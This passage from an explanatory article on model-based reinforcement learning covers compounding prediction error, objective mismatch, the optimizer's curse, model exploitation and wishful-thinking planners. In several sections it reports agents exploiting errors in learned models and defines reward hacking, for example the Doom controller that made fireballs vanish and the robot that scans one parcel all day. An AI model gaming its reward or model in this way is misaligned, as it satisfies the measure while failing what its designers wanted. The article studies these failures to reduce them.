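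*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the improved limit to calculate how far ahead an agent can plan before its model might badly misrank two policies. The guaranteed horizon grows roughly with the square root of 1/ε, so to plan twice as far with the same guarantee, the agent needs a model about four times as accurate.

Typical errors can be far smaller than any of these limits. The machine is a worst case because it loses all its later rewards after a single breakdown, and most mistakes don't do that much damage. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of the lemma that counts only the errors in situations the policy gets into, and multiplies each one by the gap between the best and worst returns the model predicts from the next state onwards. If a robot that takes a wrong turn can always get back on course after losing at most 2 points, the limit for H = 200 and ε = 0.01 falls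 from 199 to about 4. But using this version still requires knowing how wrong the model is in those situations, and a new plan may lead to situations that nobody has tested.

Total variation distance also ignores how far off a prediction is. A model that always places the robot 1 mm from its true position gets the worst possible score, the same as one that places it in another building. For models that predict positions or images, the calculation with L is often more informative.

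### How recent models hold up over long rollouts

Rao and colleagues measured how errors compound by dividing the error of a rollout by the error the same model makes when it receives the true state at every step. After 60 steps, this ratio was about 2.4 for a network that predicts the drone's next state directly and about 1.4 for their own model, which predicts a compressed numerical description of the state. Their full system also reduced the average position error from 8.80 m to 1.43 m. More than half of that improvement came from using built-in rules of motion to turn the descriptions back into positions. When an ordinary network did this conversion instead, the error was 5.56 m.

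Prediction errors also grow in models of robot arms. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compares example rollouts on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. In several of them, clear errors began at step 50 for a model in the style of LeWorldModel, a small world model published earlier that year. By step 100, its predictions were badly corrupted in all three examples from the longest tasks. A model trained specifically for long rollouts did better. Although the rollouts were imperfect, policies improved when trained on longer ones, at least within the range tested, possibly because longer rollouts more often reach the end of the task, where the policy gets feedback on whether it succeeded.

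Language models that predict in words also get less accurate the further ahead they predict. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, tested several on ScienceWorld, a text-based game about science experiments, and scored the facts in each prediction out of 100. A model that predicted step by step, reading its own output each time, fell from 94 at one step to 74 at ten. One that read all the actions and predicted only the final state fell from 97 to 80. The second model never reads its own predictions, so feeding errors back in can't be the only reason distant predictions are worse, and keeping track of ten actions at once is also hard.

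Wang and colleagues' own method does both jobs in one pass. The model lists what each action changes, and ordinary code applies those changes to the starting description. The method scored 96 at one step and 89 at ten.

They also added an invented loss of $5,000 a week to the model's description of a company in a business simulation, to see how long the effects of a false fact would last. The step-by-step model's score fell by 8 to 14 points at every distance from one step to ten. With the new method, the score fell by an average of 1.7 points, though part of the difference came from extra training, as an earlier version's score had fallen by 5.4. An irrelevant false fact barely changed either score.

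*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* concludes that several methods reduce compounding error, but none eliminates it. Many planners simply use shorter rollouts.

### Accuracy where decisions depend on it

Training rewards a model for average accuracy, but the model can still be wrong where a decision depends on it, as in the example of the delivery robot's door. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem *objective mismatch* in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

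They trained 1,000 models of cartpole, where a moving cart must balance a pole, and 2,400 of half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. For each model, they measured the likelihood, which is the probability the model assigned to the recorded next states, and the average reward of an agent that planned with it. If likelihood reliably predicted reward, the correlation between the two would be close to 1.

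| Records used to measure likelihood | Cartpole | Half-cheetah |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert runs | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| The learning agent's own runs | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole range of states | −0.06 | 0.19 |

In a second experiment, the researchers looked for a model that was accurate but bad for planning. Starting with a good cartpole model, they changed only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the agent's reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The planned movements were similar except at one moment, when a small change in the predictions led to a very different outcome.

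Lambert and colleagues then gave more weight in training to records close to an expert's path. This helped when there were few records, but the method only works if somebody already knows a good path. Training too narrowly on that path made planning worse, because the model couldn't predict what would happen when the agent strayed from it.

These were small models of simple tasks, but a similar mismatch has appeared in a recent model. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, the independent researcher Joyjeet Singh (2026) compared three versions of LeWorldModel on a task in which a dot moves between two rooms. One was the version its developers released, and the other two were reproductions Singh made before and after fixing mistakes in the preparation of the training data. The table gives each model's one-step error as a fraction of the error from assuming that nothing moves,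 and how often the planner reached its goal within 50 steps.

| Version | One-step error | Goals 25 frames ahead | Goals 100 frames ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early reproduction | 0.83 | 78% | 54% |
| Released model | 0.41 | 84% | 12% |
| Corrected reproduction | 0.12 | 94% | 20% |

The planner did better with more accurate models when the goal was nearby, but when the goal was distant, the least accurate of the three models worked best by far. With the other two, the planner overshot, and on average the dot finished further from the goal than if it had moved at random. Allowing 150 steps instead of 50 raised the success rate to 80% with the least accurate model, but only to 14% and 26% with the others.

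In this small study, Singh trained each reproduction once and tested each model on 50 episodes per setting. The model that did best on distant goals also received one past frame rather than three, which could explain the result. Singh's result doesn't contradict Zholus and colleagues' finding that prediction error is a good guide to planning, because they measured error over whole rollouts and Singh measured it over single steps. In Wang and colleagues' tests on a third set of text games, the model that was most accurate one step ahead was the least accurate 20 steps ahead.

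A planner also needs predictions that change correctly when the action changes. Wang and colleagues split the history of each simulated company into different futures, such as aggressive growth and cost cutting, and gave the models the actions for one of them. Two models that had averaged 81 and 82 out of 100 for accuracy were slightly worse at matching the actions to the right future than a forecaster with no information about which future it was predicting. Such a model can forecast accurately and still be little help in choosing between actions. *World-in-World* (2025), a benchmark that lets agents act on a model's predictions, found that success depends more on how well those predictions follow the agent's actions than on how realistic they look. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) draws the same conclusion from recent work on robots.

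### Rewards for states that never occur

The simulation lemma above assumes that the agent knows the reward for every state. But a rollout can drift into states that are impossible in reality, and then it isn't clear what the reward should be.

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) uses the example of Shooter, a simple game in which a spaceship fires at targets. The player loses 1 point for each bullet fired and gains 10 for a hit or 20 for a bullseye. The shape of the explosion shows the kind of hit. As in Mini-Golf, the model predicts each pixel from a small patch around it. When a bullet is about to hit a bullseye, some of the patches don't include the bullet, so the model gets part of the explosion wrong and predicts an image that never appears in the real game.

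A reward function learned from real frames could give this impossible picture any score. So could the game's own reward function, even if it is correct for every frame that can occur in the game. If the score is 0, the planner will treat shots that hit the bullseye as wasted. The most useful score is 20, because this model produces the flawed picture after a bullseye. Another model might produce a similar picture after a miss, so the best score depends on the model's particular mistakes.

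Talvitie's solution is to run the model and the real game side by side with the same actions, and to train the reward function to give each predicted picture the reward that the game gave at that moment. In the experiments, this allowed good planning with a flawed model, while a reward function learned in the ordinary way, or even a perfect one, could lead to complete failure. The theoretical guarantee covers only environments without chance events and rollouts whose actions don't depend on the state.

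The same problem can affect agents that learn from rollouts scored by a reward predictor, as Dreamer 4 did. An agent can miss a good plan if its score is too low, and a planner that searches for the highest predicted return can choose a plan because its score is too high.

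## Why searching for the best plan selects the model's mistakes

Prediction errors make some plans look better than they are and others worse. If an agent picked plans at random, these errors could cancel out on average. But a planner picks the plan with the best predicted outcome, which may rank first because it is good or because its prediction is too optimistic. The more plans the agent compares, the larger the overestimate for the chosen plan is likely to be.

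### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the delivery robot has several routes to choose from, each taking exactly 10 minutes. Its prediction for each route has an independent, normally distributed error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 minute. No single prediction is biased, but the robot takes the route with the shortest predicted time.

| Routes compared | Average predicted time of the chosen route | True time |
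| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 8.5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 100 | 7.5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1,000 | 6.8 minutes | 10 minutes |

The chosen prediction is too favourable by about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 candidates, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. These figures come from the distribution of the largest error. If one error is below x with probability F(x), the largest of n independent errors is below x with probability F(x)ⁿ, because all n have to be below x.

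The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a proof that doesn't depend on normal errors or equally good options. The proof compares the option the agent chose with the truly best one. The agent chose the option with the highest predicted value, so that option's predicted value is at least as high as the best option's, while its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning predicted value minus true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. If the predictions are unbiased, the best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

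When all the routes are equally good, the robot is late for its appointments but couldn't have picked a better route. When they differ, it can also pick the wrong one. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice between three options whose true values are evenly spaced. Their original figures for the average overestimate were too low, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced them with these:

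| Gap between neighbouring options, in standard deviations of the error | Average overestimate, in the same units | Chance of picking the best option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The curse is more harmful when the model predicts some plans more accurately than others. Suppose the robot has one familiar route, which it correctly predicts will take 10 minutes. It also has some unfamiliar routes. Each takes 11 minutes, and the predictions for them have the same 1-minute standard deviation as before. With one unfamiliar route, the robot wrongly prefers it 16% of the time. With nine, it picks one of them 79% of the time, and with 99 it almost always does. Searching more widely makes this robot slower, even though its predictions are no worse.

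Smith and Winkler propose combining each prediction with what the agent knew beforehand. Suppose routes in this building typically take 10 minutes, with a standard deviation of 1 minute, and the prediction errors have the same standard deviation. The agent should then treat a predicted 7 minutes as 8.5. This removes the optimizer's curse if the agent's starting estimate is correct. Ben-Haim asks where the agent would get the probabilities it needs, which is a serious problem for plans unlike any it has tried.

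### Shared errors and searches that follow gradients

Errors in a world model are rarely independent, and the correlation between them affects how much the agent overrates the option it picks. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each of which the agent overrates or underrates by the same fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one option looks too good, and the agent overrates the option it picks by half the fixed amount on average. If both errors always go the same way, choosing between the options adds no bias. If they always go opposite ways, the agent always picks the overrated option.

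A robot that overestimates its own speed by 10% will underestimate the time for every route, but it will still rank them correctly. Similar plans tend to share errors, so a planner that compares 1,000 slight variations of one plan has far fewer than 1,000 independent chances to be wrong. But many planners generate more than one batch of candidates, and the cross-entropy method concentrates each new batch around the best-scoring candidates, even if they scored well because of an error.

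Other planners follow gradients. They calculate how the predicted cost would change if each action changed slightly, adjust all the actions in the direction that lowers it fastest, and repeat. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, show why this puts greater demands on the model than choosing from a fixed list. Let the *optimism* of a plan be its true cost minus its predicted cost. Then:

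direction of search = direction that lowers true cost + direction that raises optimism

A search can therefore improve the predicted score by finding plans that the model is more wrong about. Even an error that is small everywhere can dominate the direction of the search if it changes steeply from one action to the next.

They measured this on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze. At 720 points during the robot's runs, they stopped a gradient planner after different numbers of steps, carried out each plan from the same simulator state and compared the result with the prediction. The first 10 planning steps reduced the average actual distance from the goal, measured in the model's compressed description of the image, from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it was 23.4, although the predicted distance had kept falling, and optimism had risen from 8.6 to 16.7.

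A second test measured how well the same model could identify the best plans in sets of eight from three sources.

| Source of the eight plans | Correlation between predicted and true ranking | How often the model picked the best plan | Average optimism | True error of the chosen plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 17.4 | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions from similar situations | 0.41 | 27% | 1.9 | 30.1 |
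| A network trained to propose plans for a given goal | 0.28 | 22% | 1.2 | 23.0 |

Picking at random would find the best plan 12.5% of the time. The model could rank ordinary plans moderately well, but its predicted scores for the plans the search produced gave no information about which was better. The recorded plans were the easiest to rank but the least useful, because nobody had chosen them for the current goal.

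Planners that only sample can run into the same problem. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) treats some failed plans as *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that a search has tuned to make a neural network give a wrong answer. In three test settings, 52%, 16% and 7% of the planners' final plans were adversarial. Limiting every action to the range in the training data changed these rates to 37%, 16% and 1%. A sequence of individually normal actions can still be absent from that data.

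### An agent that found ways to stop the fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber gave the best-known early example in *World Models* (2018). They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a scenario from the video game Doom where monsters throw fireballs at the player from across a room. They trained a world model on the recordings and then trained a small controller entirely inside the model, rewarding the controller for every time step it survived.

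In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from shooting at all during some episodes. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move in a way that made it vanish. No movement has this effect in the real game. The controller also had access to the model's internal memory, which a player of the real game lacks, and this made such tricks easier to find.

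Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's mistakes harder to find by adding randomness to its predictions, using a setting called temperature. An episode lasted at most 2,100 steps.

| Temperature | Average survival in the model | Average survival in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random survived for 210 steps in the real game, slightly longer than the agents trained at the two lowest temperatures. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so the agent had nothing to avoid and learned nothing useful. That result is therefore less a case of clever exploitation than it seems. At 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the agent did better in the game than in training.

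Newer models still contain exploitable errors like this. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner trained through a fixed world model to move a cube with a simulated robot arm. The model predicted that some grasps that missed the cube would still attach it to the arm, an error that a better search could not have corrected. The remedy was to run the planner in the real simulator, add its failures to the model's training data and retrain both. On the harder tasks, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one model and, after two rounds, from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes a similar remedy because training data from expert behaviour lacks the strange action sequences that a gradient search tries.

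### Planner overfitting

*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) compares the problem with overfitting in ordinary machine learning. A very flexible statistical model can fit the noise in a small data set and then predict new data badly. Similarly, a planner with a very large choice of policies can find one that does well under P̂ because of errors in P̂, but does badly under P. Arumugam and colleagues limit the policies that the planner may consider, much as statisticians limit the flexibility of their models.

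Let π* be the best policy of all, Π the restricted set, π_Π the truly best policy in that set and π̂ the one that looks best under the model. They prove that

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π*) − J(π_Π)] + 2 × (largest |J(π) − Ĵ(π)| in Π)

The part in square brackets is what the agent loses by ignoring policies outside the set, and it shrinks as the set grows. The rest is the loss from trusting the model, and it grows with the set because a larger set can include policies for which the model is less accurate. It has a factor of 2 because the model may underrate the best policy and overrate the chosen one.

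In the lobby, the model's time estimate is correct for the corridor and off by 9.75 minutes for the door. With both routes allowed, the limit on the loss is 19.5 minutes, and the actual loss is 5.5. If the programmer allows only the corridor, the limit and the loss are both zero. But if the door were open 90% of the time, the same restriction would lengthen trips by an average of 3.5 minutes.

One way to restrict the set is to plan with a discount factor γ lower than the true one, as Nan Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2015. At γ = 0, the planner considers only the immediate reward, so its choice doesn't depend on the predicted transitions. As γ rises, more policies could be the best, depending on what the model predicts. In an environment with ten states and two actions, there can be up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such policies.

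Arumugam and colleagues repeated Jiang's experiment in random environments of that size, with models fitted to between 5 and 50 short recorded runs. The true discount factor was 0.99, but agents did best when they planned with an intermediate one, and the best value rose with the number of recorded runs. The results were similar when the planner assumed that it would sometimes act at random. A plan that needs an exact sequence of lucky predictions scores badly under that assumption. They also found overfitting in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where they restricted the complexity of the policy.

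These methods limit the damage without identifying which predictions are wrong. Other methods try to identify them by penalizing plans the model is uncertain about.

### Model exploitation as a reversed ranking

Researchers usually speak of *model exploitation* when a policy achieves high returns in the model that don't carry over to the real environment, which is how *RENEW* (2026) uses the term. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues define it by comparing two policies. A learned model is exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that

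J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

The delivery robot's model meets this definition, since the corridor is better in reality and the door is better in the model.

The definition differs from the usual one in two ways. It excludes a model that greatly overestimates the return of every policy but ranks them all correctly, and it includes a model that underestimates a good policy. For example, the robot that gives a 50% chance to a door open 90% of the time always takes the corridor. The predicted return of its plan isn't inflated, but its model ranks the two routes in the wrong order.

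The definition of model exploitation follows Joar Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition of *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well on its reward while doing badly at what its designers wanted. For example, a robot that earns points for scanning parcels might scan the same parcel all day. Their definition applies when two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders in the same environment. Model exploitation replaces the two reward functions with two models of the environment and keeps the reward fixed.

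The mathematics is less similar. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards for every situation and action, each multiplied by how often the policy gets there, with later visits discounted. Doubling a reward doubles its contribution, but changing one transition probability changes how often the agent reaches many other situations, some of which may lead back to where it started. Probabilities also have to add up to 1, while rewards can be any number. Skalse's proofs rely on the simpler behaviour of rewards, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed new proofs.

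They show that every case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking by constructing a false reward that scores each situation and action by how much more often π′ gets there than π. The reverse isn't always possible. For example, an agent might choose between always pressing a red button and always pressing a blue one, with a point for each press of the red one. A false reward could favour blue, but no false belief about what the buttons do to the environment could change the score.

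### Why a large set of policies always contains a reversal

The main theorem applies to any set that contains a policy and every other policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from its own, such as the set of all policies. On such a set, a learned model either ranks every pair of policies as the real environment does or reverses at least one pair. The only exceptions are when all policies in the set are equally good, either in reality or according to the model.

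The theorem rules out a cautious model that treats some policies as equal when one is better but never prefers the worse one. A model that fails to reproduce the full ranking must rank some worse policy above a better one.

In the proof, each policy is a point on a map, and its return is the height of the ground there. One map shows returns in the real environment, and the other shows returns in the model. The *gradient* at a point is the direction in which the ground rises fastest.

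Suppose that at some point the true return rises fastest to the north, but the predicted return rises fastest to the north-east. A short step mostly east and slightly south then raises the predicted return and lowers the true return, so the policies at the two ends of the step are a reversed pair. Such a step exists whenever the two gradients point in different directions. If they point in opposite directions, a short step along either gradient produces a reversed pair.

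The model can avoid a reversal only if the gradients point the same way at every point in the neighbourhood. The two maps then have the same contour lines, and uphill is the same direction on both, so they rank all the points in the same order. The rankings also match outside the neighbourhood, because in an environment with finitely many states and actions the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. Two such functions can't have the same gradient directions throughout one small region and different ones elsewhere.

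The theorem also applies to policies that a sensible planner would consider, including the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best return, however small, and the set of policies that almost always take the same action in each state. Restricting the search as Arumugam and colleagues do can make the reversals less harmful, but it doesn't remove them if the remaining set contains a policy and all its neighbours.

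### Why a short list of policies is not a safeguard

Real planners often compare a finite list, such as 1,000 sampled action sequences. Reward hacking can sometimes be avoided when the list is finite. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any reward function and almost any finite list of policies, there is a different reward function that never reverses the original's ordering of two policies but doesn't produce exactly the same ranking. Bhamidipaty and colleagues looked for a similar guarantee for world models and found a case where it fails.

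The example has two states, with a different rewarded action in each, and three policies. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and the third takes it in only one state. The policies rank in the same order whatever the transition probabilities are. So no model ranks them differently from reality, which means none can do so without reversing a pair.

Exploitation is impossible in this counterexample, which disproves the general guarantee but doesn't show that every finite list contains a reversal. Whether any simple conditions guarantee a safe model for a finite list is an open question. The lobby example shows that a short list doesn't protect the planner, because the robot compares only two policies and still ranks them in the wrong order.

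A finite list of policies does help if the model is accurate enough. The model will rank them all correctly if its error on each return is less than half the smallest difference between any two true returns. In the lobby, where the routes differ by 5.5 minutes, errors below 2.75 minutes would not change which route ranks first. But as the list grows, some policies will usually have closer true returns, so the model has to be more accurate to rank them correctly.

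### How much harm a reversal does

The theorem proves that a reversed pair of policies exists, but not that the two differ by any minimum amount or that a planner will ever choose between them. If the robot tries the door 51% of the time instead of 50%, its predicted average time falls by about 0.04 minutes while its true average rises by about 0.06 minutes. This is a reversal, but it slows the robot by only a few seconds. The theorem also covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, where the agent can see the current state.

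Bhamidipaty and colleagues measure the size of a reversal by the largest difference in return that both models can predict between two plans while disagreeing about which plan is better. They calculated this for two false models of a three-state environment where returns could not exceed 10.

| Total variation distance from the true model | Largest reversal | Guaranteed upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
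| 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
| 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

The model with the smaller error allowed a reversal more than six times as large. Both reversals were well below the upper limits from the simulation lemma. Those limits also determine how far ahead an agent can safely plan. The table covers only policies that take one action with the same probability in every state, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't estimate typical harm. Researchers have to measure trained agents to find out how much exploitation matters in practice.

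### What MuZero's model can evaluate

MuZero searches with a model that predicts rewards, the value of later situations and the actions that MuZero's own search would choose, but not what the agent will see. *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such a model can evaluate plans that the agent wouldn't normally follow.

They trained 30 agents on cartpole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, all without random events. In situations each agent encountered, they listed every possible sequence of eight actions in cartpole and of four in the other two games. They then compared the reward the model predicted for each sequence with the reward the sequence would actually earn. The model's prediction errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This held in all three games and seemed to become clearer with more training,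 possibly because the agents' behaviour became less varied.

Most of the unlikely sequences are bad, so errors about them might not matter. The researchers therefore also tested early versions of the model on the better policies that the same agent learned later. In cartpole and Lunar Lander, the early models made large errors. A planner with such a model can't reliably recognize an improvement. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the test extended only five steps ahead.

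MuZero normally begins its search with the actions its policy network recommends. To test the model without this guidance, He and colleagues gave every action equal priority and scored the ends of branches with random rollouts in the model instead of MuZero's value network. This search worked to some extent in cartpole, but did much worse than the same search with the true rules. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

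When the policy network guided the search again, planning improved on the network's own choices in cartpole and Lunar Lander, though much less than planning with the true rules did. It didn't improve on them in Breakout. The researchers also checked the sequences that the search explored in cartpole, and the model's errors were smaller when the policy network guided the search. The guidance saves time and keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

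The model's errors therefore follow the same pattern as in the example of the familiar and unfamiliar routes. He and colleagues measured the size of the errors but not their direction, so their results don't show how often the search picked an overrated plan. They also tested only one kind of model. Models that learn to predict images as well as rewards get more information from each recorded step and might generalize better.

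### Imagined and real rewards in DreamerV3

In *When the World Model Lies*, Khassanov (2026) measured whether imagined rewards were too high or too low in DreamerV3, a predecessor of the Minecraft agent Dreamer 4. Both agents improve their policies using imagined rollouts and predicted rewards. Khassanov trained DreamerV3 five times on a version of AntMaze in which the agent gets almost no reward from real experience, and compared the average imagined reward with the average real reward in the agent's stored experience.

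| Steps in the environment | Imagined reward | Real reward in stored experience | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 50 |
| 300,000 | 0.80 | 0.012 | 67 |
| 500,000 | 1.50 | 0.030 | 50 |

The ratio was already about 50 at the first measurement. During training, the absolute difference between imagined and real reward grew from about 0.1 to about 1.5. When Khassanov tested the agent in the maze, its return stayed below 0.05. In a version of the task with frequent rewards for progress, the difference stayed below 0.05. This suggests that the agent needs regular real rewards to correct its predictions. An agent that never reaches the goal collects few records of what earns a reward there and keeps training on its own guesses.

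The ratio of fifty doesn't directly measure how wrong the predictions were for a given plan, because the stored experience includes actions by earlier versions of the policy, while the imagined rollouts come from the current one. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by carrying out each plan from the state in which the agent made it. Khassanov's comparison also can't separate errors about where the robot will go from errors about which places are rewarding, and it doesn't test whether the model ranked a worse policy above a better one.

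Khassanov proposes an early warning based on the *KL divergence* between the model's prediction of its next internal state and the state it infers after seeing the next image. This divergence fell about 50,000 steps before the difference in rewards appeared, and the two had a correlation of −0.91. But the divergence fell throughout training while the difference in rewards rose, so they would correlate strongly even if neither affected the other.

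*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) identifies another way in which Dreamer-type models can overestimate returns. The models' rollouts drift towards situations well represented in the training data, so a plan that would really take the agent somewhere unfamiliar can seem to lead somewhere familiar and rewarding.

A planner can avoid large overestimates. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested a gradient planner on Acrobot, a simulated two-part pendulum that the agent has to swing upright. Across three training runs, with ten test episodes each, predicted and actual returns differed only slightly, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned after every step.

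## Plans built backwards from the desired outcome

Some planners start with the desired result and look for actions that would lead to it, whereas most of those described so far start with actions and predict their results. Starting with the result can greatly shorten the search, because a robot trying to reach a particular room can ignore every route that ends somewhere else. But the planner may assume without checking that a route exists, or that the one it has found will work.

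### Wishful thinking as a planning error

The post *backchaining causes wishful thinking*, from the online forum LessWrong, attributes people's wishful thinking to *backchaining*. This means starting from a goal, finding an action that would achieve it, finding a way to meet that action's preconditions, and continuing until the chain reaches something the planner can do now. To be in the room, the delivery robot has to go through the door, so the door has to be open. Of the doors it has tried, 19 out of 20 were open, so it counts that precondition as met. Backchaining needs only one way to meet each precondition and doesn't include a search for reasons the precondition might fail, such as a caretaker who locks this particular door.

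The post's author thinks this does little harm with physical actions. Someone who puts a rock in a fire doesn't need to weigh the evidence that it's there, and someone who pokes a stick into a termite mound can pull it out and check it for termites. If a step fails, the planner usually notices and tries something else.

The post's main claim is that the mind treats believing something as another kind of action, and builds chains of inference with the same mechanisms it uses to make plans. One plausible reason is then enough to add a belief to the chain. But believing that a door is open doesn't open it, and a false belief seldom produces an immediate sign of error. If ten independent inferences each have a 60% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only 0.6%.

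Commenters raised several objections. One pointed out that an animal that did this all the time would die, and asked how anyone could test the idea. The author didn't know how to test it in people, but about 24 years earlier had written a program that used one inference engine both to reason and to plan. The program did neither well enough to support a conclusion.

The original post said that the final goal of a plan is a belief. Another commenter asked whether the author would then be indifferent between saving the world and taking a pill that causes the belief that the world has been saved. The author withdrew the statement and replied that a planner can represent the two outcomes separately, so that a plan succeeds only if the simulated world is saved, not if the planner in it merely believes so. This answers the pill objection but doesn't solve the original problem, because a planner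 whose goal is to save the actual world can still be too quick to assume that its plan will do so.

The hypothesis remains untested as an account of human psychology. It is more useful as a description of a fault in a planning program, because a programmer can check whether the program ever looks for evidence against a precondition. A planner can look for that evidence or fail to, whether it works backwards or forwards. The delivery robot in the first example planned forwards and still acted on a false estimate, which counts against the post's suggestion that a forward planner would avoid the bias, though it would need a vast search.

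### Reasoning from the prize

A numerical example shows the same error. A gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while a safe action always pays 3. Suppose an agent has records of many rounds in which people chose each action half the time. It wants 10, so it looks up what people did in the rounds that paid 10. They always gambled, so the agent gambles too, and earns 1 on average instead of 3. Its mistake is to treat those rounds as evidence that gambling reliably pays 10.

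A less crude method gives some weight to every outcome and more to better ones. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains how to treat planning as a problem of this kind. The agent takes the ordinary probability of each possible trajectory, multiplies it by exp(total reward), and asks which actions are most probable under the new weights. For the gamble, this gives

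weight of winning = 0.1 × e¹⁰ ≈ 2,203

weight of losing = 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9

apparent chance of winning = 2,203 / (2,203 + 0.9) ≈ 0.9996

The safe action gets a weight of e³, or about 20. If the agent started out equally likely to choose either action, it now gambles 99% of the time. Levine warns that this calculation is optimistic and encourages risk-taking, since one very good outcome can outweigh terrible outcomes that are much more likely.

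The desire for 10 has changed the estimate of what is likely, which the delivery robot's reward did not do. This can't happen in an environment without chance events. Each sequence of actions there has only one result, so the weights affect only which actions the agent prefers, and the inference is sound.

Levine's remedy for random environments is to hold the dynamics fixed, so the agent can change the probabilities of its own actions but not those of chance events. It matches the weighted trajectories as closely as it can under that constraint. The probability of winning the gamble stays at 0.1, and the agent scores each action by its average reward, which is 1 for the gamble and 3 for the safe action. It chooses between them in proportion to e¹ and e³, so it picks the safe action 88% of the time.

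| Method | How often the agent gambles | Average return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the rounds that paid 10 | 100% | 1 |
| Weight by exp(reward), chance events included | 99% | 1.02 |
| Weight by exp(reward), chance events held fixed | 12% | 2.76 |
| Choose the highest average | 0% | 3 |

The agent still gambles 12% of the time because this framework favours some randomness by design. Larger rewards reduce this effect, and multiplying them all by 5 would make the agent choose the safe action almost every time.

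Holding the dynamics fixed stops the agent's wishes from altering its forecast, but the forecast may already be wrong. If P̂ gave the gamble a 50% chance of paying 10, the gamble's predicted average payoff would be 5, and the agent would prefer it even without wishful thinking.

### Models that copy lucky episodes

Some widely used agents learn much like the agent that looked up the winning rounds. The best-known is Decision Transformer, a neural network trained on recorded episodes to predict the next action from the current situation and the return that the episode went on to earn. An operator asks for a high return, and the agent takes the action the network predicts. The network doesn't predict what that action will cause. The method implicitly assumes that actions that came before a good result will bring it about again.

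Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this fails in random environments. In their simplest example, the records contain three actions in equal numbers. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time, but loses so much the rest of the time that its average is −2.5. An agent that asks for a return of 1 copies every episode that earned exactly that, and a third of those are lucky gambles. Its average return is therefore

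(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) ≈ −0.17

More data or a larger network wouldn't help, because the network has correctly learned what people did in those episodes. Its training leaves out the episodes in which the same gamble went badly.

Their main theorem covers goals that some recorded episodes reached, and it assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. Such an agent can achieve one of these goals every time if and only if learning that an episode reached the goal would not change the probability of anything the environment did, given the actions so far. In the choice between 3 and a gamble for 10, learning that a round paid 10 raises the probability of a win from 0.1 to 1, so the agent can't count on getting 10. Learning that a round paid 3 doesn't change the probability of any chance event, so the agent can ask for 3 and get it every time.

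Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, removes luck from the label on each episode. One network sorts the recorded episodes into groups. Another predicts the next situation from the current situation, the action and the group. Training penalizes the first network whenever the group helps with this prediction, since the group must then contain information about chance events. Training also encourages the groups to reflect what the agent did, because otherwise the network could put every episode in the same group. ESPER then labels each episode with its group's average return and trains the agent to act on those averages. In the example, an ideal grouping would put lucky and unlucky gambles together and label them all −2.5.

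Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and with CQL, a method that estimates the value of each action. The best possible average score on each task is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gambling example | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
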